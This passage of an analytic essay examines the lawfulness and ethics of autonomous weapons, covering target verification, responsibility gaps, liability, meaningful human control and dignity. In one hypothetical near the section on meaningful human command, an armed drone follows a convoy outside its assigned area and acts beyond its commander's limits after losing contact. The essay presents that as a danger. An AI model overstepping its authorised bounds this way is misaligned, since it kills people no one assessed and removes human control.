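The duty continues after activation because of the fourth element. Staff can establish in advance that a model of rocket launcher is a military objective, but that doesn't establish whether the object in front of the sensor is one. Sari points to the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have taken a similar approach. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to treat attacks as lawful on the basis of the character of the zones they hit, and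 required that civilians and combatants be distinguished case by case. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, the duty to keep checking a target continues after it is put on an approved list.

An autonomous weapon finds its specific target only after launch, so the user cannot have finished verifying that target before launching the weapon.

Sari uses two configurations to show how much of the duty then passes to the machine. In the first, modelled on the Harpy, users complete the legal characterisation beforehand by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and setting how certain a match must be. The other three elements fall wholly or partly to the weapon, but its share of the work is modest because the signal it looks for is the feature that defines the target category. It also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, so it need not track the target for long.

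The second is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that uses a camera and deep learning to recognise targets. Normally the pilot assigns a target to each munition. Sari imagines a similar system that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among the targets. People still choose the target categories and the required level of certainty, but the machine does more of the verification. It identifies targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the facts that make something a lawful target. It also has to follow the chosen vehicle until impact without confusing it with another. If it keeps learning and adjusts its own target profiles, it starts to alter the legal categories people gave it.

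Setting the level of certainty is hard because states disagree on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. An officer can apply a phrase like "reasonable certainty" without turning it into a percentage, but someone who programs a weapon to attack when it finds a match usually has to pick a threshold.

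### Where Sari and the ICRC part ways

The ICRC holds that people may never delegate the judgment that an attack is lawful. Sari replies that both of his example systems already perform part of the legal duty when they decide that an object belongs to the target category. If the law reserved every such step to people, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, and the ICRC does not claim that. He would ask instead whether a machine can perform each element of the duty to the standard the law sets for people. In principle, a machine could perform all four elements, provided it was reliable enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

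Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, so Sari thinks people must take part in verification whenever they can do it with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. The ICRC similarly holds that an attacker who could use a weapon that lets a person intervene may be obliged to choose it, and cannot use the autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for not doing so.

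Feasibility also explains how the law can treat the Phalanx differently from a patrolling drone. Someone usually has time to look at a tank on a quiet road before the drone attacks it, but may not have time to look at an incoming missile before the Phalanx has to fire.

Sari acknowledges that his view of the timing creates a difficulty with proportionality. Since the weighing has to follow verification, someone or something has to do it after launch. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, but that would slow the attack. It could do the weighing itself, but almost everyone agrees that current AI can't do this adequately. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, but that would make it much less useful.

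Sari has the better argument on timing. The ICRC itself accepts that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers should keep collecting information during the attack where feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users can complete the assessment at activation. But the ICRC is right that a good check at the end does not make up for a careless launch. In both of Sari's configurations, people choose the target categories and the search area before the machine does anything.

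### An armoured vehicle and its crew

Suppose a drone is allowed to strike armoured vehicles for six hours in an area of 10 km by 10 km, about the size of Paris. A car travelling at 40 km/h crosses that area in fifteen minutes, so the traffic could change completely 24 times in those six hours. In the fourth hour, an enemy crew stops, climbs out and stands beside its vehicle with raised hands, but the vehicle still matches the drone's target profile.

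In this example, the attack is planned and supervised. The staff chose this area because an enemy brigade has to cross it to reach a river. They have confirmed that the villagers have left and that no ambulances, peacekeepers or friendly units are using armoured vehicles there. An operator watches the drone's video and can call off an attack. If the drone loses its link to the operator, it stops attacking.

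- *Article 48.* The brigade's vehicles are military objectives by nature, and the staff have good reason to think that no other armoured vehicles are in the area.
- *Article 51(4).* They are aiming at the vehicles of a known enemy unit, with a warhead whose effects they can limit.
- *Article 51(5)(b).* They have weighed the small amount of civilian harm they expect against the advantage of delaying the brigade.
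- *Article 57.* They have checked what they could before launch, and the operator checks the rest as each vehicle appears.

Once the crew surrenders, Article 41 also prohibits making them the object of attack. The operator sees their raised hands and calls off the drone. An operator who saw them and let the strike go ahead could hardly claim to have been attacking only the vehicle. If friendly troops are about to capture the vehicle, destroying it may no longer bring any definite advantage, and Article 57(2)(b) would then also require the operator to stop. The proportionality rule might not have protected the crew, since the wording of Article 51(5)(b) covers only harm to civilians and their property.

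With neither prior planning nor human involvement after launch, the drone searches the same area for the same six hours, but nobody chose those limits for this attack. The area is the drone's default search pattern, and six hours is how long its battery lasts. A unit launches the drone because it is available, and nobody watches the video.

- *Article 48.* The profile describes things that are usually military objectives. An armoured ambulance might match it too, and nobody has asked whether there are any in the area.
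- *Article 51(4).* On the ICRC's reasoning, the attack is indiscriminate from the moment of launch, more than three hours before the crew surrenders.
- *Article 51(5)(b).* Nobody has estimated either the civilian harm or the military advantage.
- *Article 57.* The only verification is the match between the sensor data and the profile. The unit skipped checks that it could easily have made, and nobody is in a position to cancel the attack.

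The drone dives, and the crew die beside their vehicle.

The unit could argue that it attacked a lawful object and that the deaths were an accident. That would be a good defence for an artillery crew whose shell was already in the air when the soldiers raised their hands. It is much weaker for people who sent out a weapon to spend six hours searching for targets, because surrender is a normal part of war and they should have allowed for it.

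Software that made the drone break off whenever people were standing near the target would have spared the crew. But an army might not want such software, because it would also spare any enemy crew that left one man outside the vehicle. The launch would still have been unlawful, because the unit knew nothing about the area it sent the drone into.

With the same plan but no operator, the launch might be lawful, and the crew would probably still die. Its lawfulness would depend largely on whether six hours was too long to leave the drone unwatched in a place where soldiers might surrender. Twenty minutes would be easier to defend. This attack, which only the wide claim forbids, is much less clearly unlawful than the one the narrow claim forbids.

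### Discretion and the right to life

In a 2016 book chapter, the international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion Sari wants to avoid. Their reason, in Sari's summary, is that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot do so.

This argument is appealing partly because nobody can list every exception in advance. An officer ordered to destroy every vehicle on a road can notice something unforeseen, such as a crew waving bedsheets, and hold fire. When an unsupervised drone encounters the same situation, the people who wrote its instructions are not there to reconsider them.

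It is hard to say when the attacker must exercise discretion. If it must be at the moment of the strike, the argument rules out the Phalanx as well as the patrolling drone, which most states do not accept. If it can be at launch, a commander who carefully chooses the target type, area and time has exercised discretion, and the argument supports only the narrow claim.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) relies on the right to life instead. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, prohibits arbitrary killing, and states cannot suspend the right to life even in wartime. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, lists a lack of predictability among the factors that can make a killing arbitrary. In its 2019 comment on the right to life, the committee put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use autonomous weapons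 by recommending that states not develop or use them unless their use is shown to conform with that right.

The argument is strongest outside war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, which often means trying to talk to the person first. If a weapon that cannot negotiate kills someone, it will be hard to show that there were no alternatives left.

The right to life adds less to the argument in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch accepts that a wartime killing is arbitrary if it violates the law of war, so the argument again depends on distinction and proportionality. The organisation thinks machines are unlikely ever to apply those rules adequately, because they lack the emotions and cultural knowledge needed to read people's intentions. This prediction about technology is more convincing for fighters in civilian clothes than for tanks, which a machine can recognise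 without understanding anyone's intentions.

### The reply that only compliance matters

Jensen replies that the rules require an analysis but do not specify who must perform it, and that machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible" of the rules rather than the best that humans can manage. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar view in 2019, saying that the goals of the treaties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that human control is useful only as a means to those ends.

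States disagree about human control over attacks. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may not be practical or desirable.

Existing weapons treaties give Jensen some support. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter large numbers of small bombs. It does not ban certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. Even this strict disarmament treaty thus left room for weapons that find their own targets after release. But a 1997 treaty bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming close. As early as 1907, states agreed that some sea mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them.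 States have mostly accepted weapons that act without a person, but have limited what they can hit and how long they stay dangerous. That record fits the ICRC's approach better than it fits a general ban.

Jensen's reply therefore works well against the wide claim but less well against the narrow one. Several of the rules an attack must comply with are about what the attacker did and expected beforehand, not about the attack's results. If the unsupervised drone had destroyed an empty tank and hurt nobody, its users would still have violated Article 57, because they had not made the checks that were feasible.

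Even if a better machine could make those checks itself, as a defender of autonomous weapons might argue, someone would have to establish before launch that it makes them well enough in that kind of place and against those targets. A unit that establishes this has begun to plan the attack, so the narrow claim no longer applies to it.

### What a weapons review can settle

An army could perhaps establish the machine's reliability once, in the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons, and then launch it anywhere. The review determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A US Army regulation also requires such reviews.

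A review of a weapon cannot replace a judgement about a particular attack. The reviewers consider the weapon in its normal or expected use, without knowing which road a unit will send it to or who lives there. Their conclusions can also go out of date. The ICRC considers a new review necessary if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. If the weapon's behaviour changes during an attack in ways the user cannot foresee, the ICRC thinks the weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere.

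### Which part of the case is strongest

The strongest legal argument is that whoever launches a weapon must first take feasible steps to find out what it is likely to hit. This duty binds even states that never joined the Protocol. The argument does not depend on whether people may delegate legal judgements to machines, which the ICRC and Sari dispute, or on predictions that machines will never be good enough. The duty applies before launch, when there is always a person who can carry it out. Someone who launches a weapon without taking these steps has broken the law, whatever the weapon then hits, though whether a court could convict them is a separate matter.

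This supports the narrow claim as a description of how the law applies to existing weapons. It does not support the wide claim, because a commander who sets tight enough limits can meet the duty without anyone deciding on the particular target. It also does not justify the word "never" in the narrow claim. On Sari's reading, if a future machine could verify targets more reliably than people do, an army could lawfully leave much more of the decision to it. Anyone who would still object to that needs a reason from outside the law of targeting.

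## Who answers when no one decided

If these weapons obeyed the law of targeting perfectly, anyone who still objected to them would need a moral reason. One possible reason is that somebody should have to answer for every killing in war.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs like this:

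1. In a just war, someone must be responsible for each death, above all for each civilian death.
2. The programmer is not responsible, barring negligence, for choices that an autonomous machine makes for itself.
3. The commander is not responsible for those choices either, because the commander's orders did not determine them.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
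6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

### Testing the premises

Sparrow defends the first premise on both moral and practical grounds. He argues that an army shows respect for the people it kills only if someone answers for their deaths. Otherwise it treats them like vermin, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible. Sparrow allows for accidents, so his principle condemns a weapon only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

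The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks this is the wrong test. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps armies already have with human soldiers. His argument answers the practical concern well but the concern about respect less well, because an army does not show its victims more respect by pointing out that it has failed others in the same way.

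The second premise is too strong. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may have had no idea that it could make this mistake, while the programmer who tested it knew. The programmer could then be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime. Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers who were not negligent. First, the manufacturer may have told the buyer about the weapon's limits, in which case responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. Second, and more important in his view, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Both reasons lead to the third premise, the first because it shifts responsibility to the commander and the second because it might excuse the commander too.

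Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for today's weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow thinks existing autonomous weapons are similar. He thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets based on something like beliefs and desires that it can revise. He compares such machines to child soldiers. A child sent to kill someone may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the officer does not control what the child does, and the child is too young to bear the blame.

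Critics reply that the person who activates the weapon accepts a known risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) points out that Sparrow's commander could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make errors. Nathan Wood (2024) likewise holds that in almost all cases some person is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for its consequences. Heller adds that these weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them, and so do not decide anything.

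The critics are right about a drone that compares shapes with a stored profile, and Sparrow would largely agree. But their reply leaves open what the person is responsible for. Someone who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes errs is responsible for taking that risk. That can be a serious wrong, but it differs from deciding to kill the people who die, much as a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian has done something different from a murderer.

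The fourth premise is the least disputed. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives, which was the point of building it. Heller mentions a few legal scholars who think a machine could have a criminal state of mind, but most people on both sides treat autonomous weapons as weapons.

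Sparrow's argument as a whole therefore applies to machines much more independent than the ones armies have. But his simpler point about landmines fits unplanned attacks better. He says that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, which implies that the question is unimportant. This objection doesn't require a machine with beliefs. It applies to a unit that sends out a drone without knowing whom it might meet, but much less to a Harpy crew that has chosen to target hostile radars in a marked area. It therefore supports the narrow claim but gives little support to the wide one.

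### Two ambulances

Suppose a drone destroys a tracked military ambulance because it matches the profile for an armoured personnel carrier. The medics and their patients die.

In one version, a commander ordered the launch. She chose a valley of four square kilometres, a time limit of forty minutes and the target profile, and the order is on record. An investigator can ask why she chose that valley, what her staff had told her about medical units there and why she thought forty minutes was safe. Her answers may convict or clear her, but either way the investigator has a decision to examine and the relatives can learn what it was.

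In the other version, the drone launched on a timetable with its factory settings. The technician who pressed the button did not choose the area. The officer who approved the timetable never looked at the settings, and the programmer had never heard of the valley. Even if all three answer every question truthfully, their answers will not explain why an armed drone was searching that valley for vehicles.

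In the second version, the officer who allowed the unit to launch armed drones without plans is still responsible for a bad decision. But that decision was about how the unit works, was perhaps made months earlier, and had nothing to do with this valley or anyone in it. The law has several ways of holding people or institutions to account, which treat such a decision very differently.

| Legal route | Who would answer | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove |
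|---|---|---|
| War crime | The person who launched, ordered or programmed the attack | A prohibited act, committed with intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A crime by subordinates under the superior's effective control, which the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct by the state's own forces that broke an international obligation |
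| Negligence or product liability | Usually the manufacturer | Carelessness or a defect that caused the harm |

### War crimes

A prosecutor has to prove the accused person's state of mind. In Heller's account, a person has intent if they use the weapon to commit the crime, and knowledge if they are virtually certain that a crime will result. Recklessness means knowing that a crime could result and going ahead anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. An honest mistake rules out all three, even if it was grossly negligent.

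In the first ambulance case, the prosecutor has the order and the intelligence file. If the file showed a field hospital in the valley, the commander will struggle to claim that she did not know an ambulance might appear.

The second case has no file, which helps the defence. The technician never asked what was in the valley, so he can truthfully say that he knew of no ambulance. The law of targeting required someone to find out, but criminal law mostly punishes people for what they knew and chose, so a defendant can be protected by not having looked. The prosecutor's best argument is that launching an armed drone without looking is itself reckless, because anyone who does it knows that protected people may be there. That argument might succeed in a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt, but it would be much harder to make under the Rome Statute.

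Heller points out that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably, especially if it broke the law of war, can hardly claim to be surprised when it does so again. Digital logs can also show who gave the weapon its instructions. Both help a prosecutor, but neither prevents the first strike on an ambulance, and a log of factory settings is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

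### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

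Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that an autonomous weapon cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so its commander would have no crime to prevent. Heller, who disagrees with the organisation about almost everything else, accepts this. Command responsibility therefore needs a human subordinate who committed a crime. If the technician in the second case committed none, his superiors are not liable under Article 28 either.

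If someone in the unit committed a crime, the prosecutor doesn't have to know who. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian army commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. Heller concludes that the gaps in responsibility unique to autonomous weapons are very narrow.

The superior's knowledge is another obstacle to liability. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for cyber weapons, which may attack months after they are authorised. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected liability for negligence and required information that had actually put the superior on notice. Under that standard, knowing what a system can do may not be enough to make a commander liable for what it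 does. Article 28 is deliberately broader, but Malik and colleagues point out that a fast machine may still produce no warning before the harm occurs. Planning would have produced some, because staff who check a valley send the commander a written record of what they find.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Heller's main reply is that ordinary war already has the same gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has the soldier's commander. If wind carries a bomb from a military base into a village, the crew is not guilty. He says what matters is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than people do.

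He is right about convictions, but a trial can establish facts even when it ends in acquittal. The soldier claims to have believed that the ambulance was a tank. A court can ask how far away it was, whether the red cross was visible and what other soldiers had reported, and may decide that the soldier is lying. In the second ambulance case, nobody had any belief about the vehicle, so a court has no belief to test. The comparison works better for the commander who planned her attack, because she at least had beliefs about the valley.

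The Minab school strike showed that a large organisation can make it hard to find anyone responsible even when people approve the attack. Heller thinks having many people involved can even help a prosecutor, since one of them may have known what the others did not. That is plausible when several people worked on the same attack, but less so when each of them worked only on a general system.

### States and manufacturers

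A claim against a state avoids having to prove anyone's state of mind. Malik and colleagues rely on Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, which attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. Armed forces are a state organ, so their attacks are attributable to the state whether a person or a machine carried them out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

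The lack of a plan may help the claimant only if the claim is that the state failed to take feasible precautions. A state that cannot produce a plan will find it hard to show that it took any precautions.

Finding a court is difficult because, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) observes, the law of war has no binding forum of its own. The claimant is usually another state, which may have reasons not to sue and also has to prove whose drone it was. Even then, a state could pay compensation without naming anyone who did wrong.

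Claims against manufacturers don't require criminal intent either. The law blog Rethinking SLIC suggests that programmers and manufacturers could be liable for mistakes or defects that lead to violations. If the drone's software could not recognise a red cross, the victims' families might call that a defect. The manufacturer would reply that it had disclosed the limitation and that the unit misused the drone by launching it without checking the area. The lack of a plan strengthens the misuse argument. In the United States, claimants also face the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, under which a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about.

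### Assigning liability in advance

If nobody would otherwise be liable for what an autonomous weapon does, states could decide beforehand who will be. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they could not control, since a volunteer has less reason to complain. But a general who accepted responsibility months in advance still cannot tell a family why the drone attacked their son's ambulance.

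In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes making the state liable. She starts with a torpedo-armed weapon that patrols a set region for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. War crimes require someone to act wilfully, which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly, so if nobody did, no one is criminally liable for the deaths. She thinks autonomous weapons are too useful for a ban to succeed, and that a ban might do harm. She compares such accidents to those of the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people without anyone intending it. Courts responded by developing modern tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause without necessarily treating them as criminals.

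In her proposal, a "war tort" is a serious violation of the law of war for which the state must answer even if no individual is guilty. She argues for strict liability, which means a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. Her second article on the subject, *War Torts* (2022), addresses a wider gap in existing law, which gives civilians no individual remedy and holds nobody liable for harm that is lawful but unintended, however many people suffer it.

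War torts would compensate the families in both ambulance cases and give states a financial reason to plan their attacks. This weakens arguments for the narrow claim that rely only on victims going uncompensated. But in the second case the state would still have no reasons to give the relatives, and Sparrow argues that relatives are entitled to reasons. A rich state might also decide that compensating families for an occasional strike on an ambulance is cheaper than employing people to check valleys.

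### More than one gap

The dispute is partly about what people mean by responsibility. Oimann (2023) sorts the literature by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can solve them. Heller accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are new. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons expose a gap that better law could fill, while Sparrow thinks the only solution is not to use the weapons. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older philosophical question about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

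Other writers divide the gap itself. Apart from the problem of finding someone to blame, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists three gaps that can open when people rely on autonomous systems:

- A moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot explain to others why a decision was made.
- A public accountability gap, when citizens get no explanation from public institutions.
- An active responsibility gap, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

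The second ambulance case has all three gaps. The active gap is the most serious, because closing it could have saved the people in the ambulance. War torts might give states an incentive to narrow it, but paying compensation does not by itself put anyone in charge of checking the valley.

Malik and colleagues address the public gap, again for cyber weapons. They would require a government to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive use. The notice would confirm that someone had assessed proportionality and identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable harm, so a government could not honestly write one for an attack that nobody had planned. Of the six national oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

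### Meaningful human control

The usual proposal for keeping someone responsible is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. This may demand less than the wide claim it resembles, because an "attack" in law can include several strikes, so a commander might control an attack without choosing each target in it.

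Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that two earlier papers, by Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020), identified as common to existing definitions:

1. Operators have enough training, experience and clear information to make informed decisions.
2. They can intervene effectively, with enough time to understand what is happening.
3. Designers and testers have made sure that the weapon is predictable and reliable.
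4. A system of accountability covers the weapon from design to decommissioning.

The most developed philosophical account comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions in 2018. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If surrender is a reason not to attack, a drone that attacks soldiers with raised hands fails this condition, even if its aim is accurate. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

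The commander in the first ambulance case could meet the tracing condition. In the second case, the programmer understood the software and perhaps some local officer understood the valley, but nobody had combined that knowledge. The condition must be read strictly here, because if one engineer's general knowledge of the weapon were enough, almost any launch would meet it. Neither condition requires a person to choose each target, so this account fits the narrow claim better than the wide one.

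US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) also supports meaningful human control. In *The End of the Loop*, he argues that the Pentagon should make it the standard for targeting and stop talking about humans "in the loop". He says that whether someone is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The term also sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be. DiNapoli wants people to exercise control at several stages, including while the system is being developed.

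Meaningful human control has a similar weakness, because nobody has agreed on how much control is enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* finds that the literature lacks a scored threshold that someone could test against a legal standard. Diplomats have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more precise.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They object mainly to the requirement that a person be able to intervene, because the enemy can jam a constant radio link and waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine worth having. Their alternative borrows from mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and limits, then act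 on its own initiative within them. An earlier paper by Kate Devitt used the term for something closer to the advance directives that patients give their doctors.

Some writers deny that a weapon release that no one decided on leaves a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment. In their view, accountability would rest on the controls and norms of the whole military unit. That suits an army's internal discipline better than a criminal court, which has to try particular people.

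In their example, an unmanned vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery and offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, and its request for guidance doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's aim was to save the soldier, and the commander approves when told.

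That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, but suppose an armed drone follows a convoy two kilometres outside its search area because destroying the convoy seems to serve the commander's aim. The drone is now attacking in a place nobody has assessed. The commander can approve the detour afterwards, but by then the people in the convoy are dead. A planned attack has become an unplanned one without anyone choosing that. If an army wants command to keep someone responsible for attacks, it must not let the machine relax its own limits on area, time and target, least of all when the machine has lost contact.

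## Whether a machine may decide that a person dies

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it almost never attacked the wrong target and the commander who launched it answered for every death. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns raised the issue at the United Nations in 2013, when he was its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns asks whether machines can select targets properly, and whether they should hold the power of life and death over people even if they can. He concludes that states should not allow fully autonomous weapons, even if those weapons would save many lives.

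This kind of objection is deontological, meaning that it would count against a weapon even if using the weapon led to the best results. Heller thinks nobody can refute such objections, because people either accept the premises or they don't. But a premise can have consequences that its defenders dislike. If it rules out robots for a reason that applies equally to howitzers, they must either oppose howitzers too or abandon the premise.

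### Dignity

The argument from dignity goes roughly like this:

1. A killing respects the victim's dignity only if someone has considered that a human life is at stake and judged that taking it is justified.
2. A machine can match a shape or a heat pattern, but it cannot understand what a life is.
3. If a machine selects the victim, nobody has considered that person's life.
4. The attack therefore treats the person as an object, even if they were a lawful target.
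5. No machine should select people to kill, however accurate it is.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, compares killing in war with a trial. In his view, due process is the right to question a rule and how officials apply it. He argues that replacing the judge with a program would take that right away, even if the program made fewer mistakes, because questioning a rule means appealing to human reason. He concludes that a person must make an informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force.

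The comparison fits policing better than war, because soldiers get no hearing. An enemy soldier asleep in a tent far behind the front is a lawful target, and her attackers don't have to let her speak first. At most, the comparison shows that someone should think about the killing beforehand.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists Asaro and Heyns among those who appeal to dignity, and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among their critics. Birnbacher objected in 2016 that conventional acts of war can have all the features that seem to make autonomous weapons an offence against dignity. Heller gives the example of a bomber crew at 25,000 feet, to whom the people below have no names or faces. He also says that most killings by drone are "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism, but whose identities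 the attackers don't know. Critics of autonomous weapons complain that a machine reduces people to data points, but a signature strike comes close to doing the same with a human pilot.

Ozlem Ulgen argues from data on drone killings in Yemen that people suffer more when they expect a machine to kill them. Heller replies that the data concern remotely piloted drones, so they are not evidence about autonomous weapons, and that someone under a falling bomb cannot know who or what aimed it. Some victims might even prefer to be killed by a machine. Duncan MacIntosh points out that a victim may also feel anguish that a human killer could take pity on them and won't.

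A defender of the dignity argument could accept Birnbacher's comparison and condemn signature strikes too. Condemning all bombing and artillery would be much harder, because it would leave a country under attack with few ways to defend itself.

Heller holds that machines decide nothing, and concludes that whoever chose the kinds of people and objects to attack has decided to kill. If he is right, the third step of the argument is false whenever that person thought seriously about the choice. A commander who has studied a valley and expects enemy soldiers there has considered their lives, even without knowing who they are. No one did so in the second ambulance case, where the drone launched on a timetable with its factory settings. Heller's reply therefore works best for planned attacks.

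Critics who rely on dignity disagree about planned attacks. In 2016, Heyns wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used, which amounts to the wide claim. By 2017, he accepted autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and objected only to full autonomy. Asaro defends the wide claim, though he would let a treaty exempt borderline cases such as missile defence.

### The right reasons

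In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument about reasons:

1. Killing someone in war is justified only if the killer does it for the right reasons.
2. A machine follows its instructions and has no reasons of its own.
3. A killing by a machine is therefore unjustified, even if the same facts would have justified a soldier in killing the same person.

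The first premise has some appeal. Suppose two guards each shoot a man who is about to throw a grenade into a crowd. One wants to save the crowd, while the other has been waiting for an excuse to kill someone of the man's religion. Most people would think much worse of the second guard. But it is less clear that his shot was wrong, since someone had to shoot the man to save the crowd. If bad reasons count only against the person who has them, a machine without reasons could still do the right thing.

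The premise also sets a high standard for soldiers. Heller quotes Daniel Lim, who calls the battlefield perhaps the worst place to expect anyone to reflect on each killing. Most soldiers in a firefight just want to survive, some kill out of hatred, and one drone pilot compared remote combat to a video game. If the premise is read strictly, much lawful killing is unjustified. Its defenders could answer that soldiers, unlike machines, are at least capable of acting for the right reasons.

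Another objection is that the reasons that count are those of the person who activated the weapon. The ICRC responded to this in 2018, arguing that an attacker should intend each specific attack (this armoured vehicle, at that street corner, now), which the user of an autonomous weapon cannot do.

Heller replies that armed forces have long used weapons and tactics that fail this test, without much ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter crew fires it in response to a sonar contact. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it detected nearby. Infantry sometimes fire at places where they only suspect the enemy is hiding, to make anyone there move or shoot back.

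These examples suggest that a general reason can be enough. A soldier who shoots at an enemy uniform usually knows nothing else about the person wearing it. A commander who sends a loitering munition to destroy an enemy unit's rocket launchers also has a general reason, which applies to whichever launcher the munition finds. The argument from reasons therefore gives the wide claim little support.

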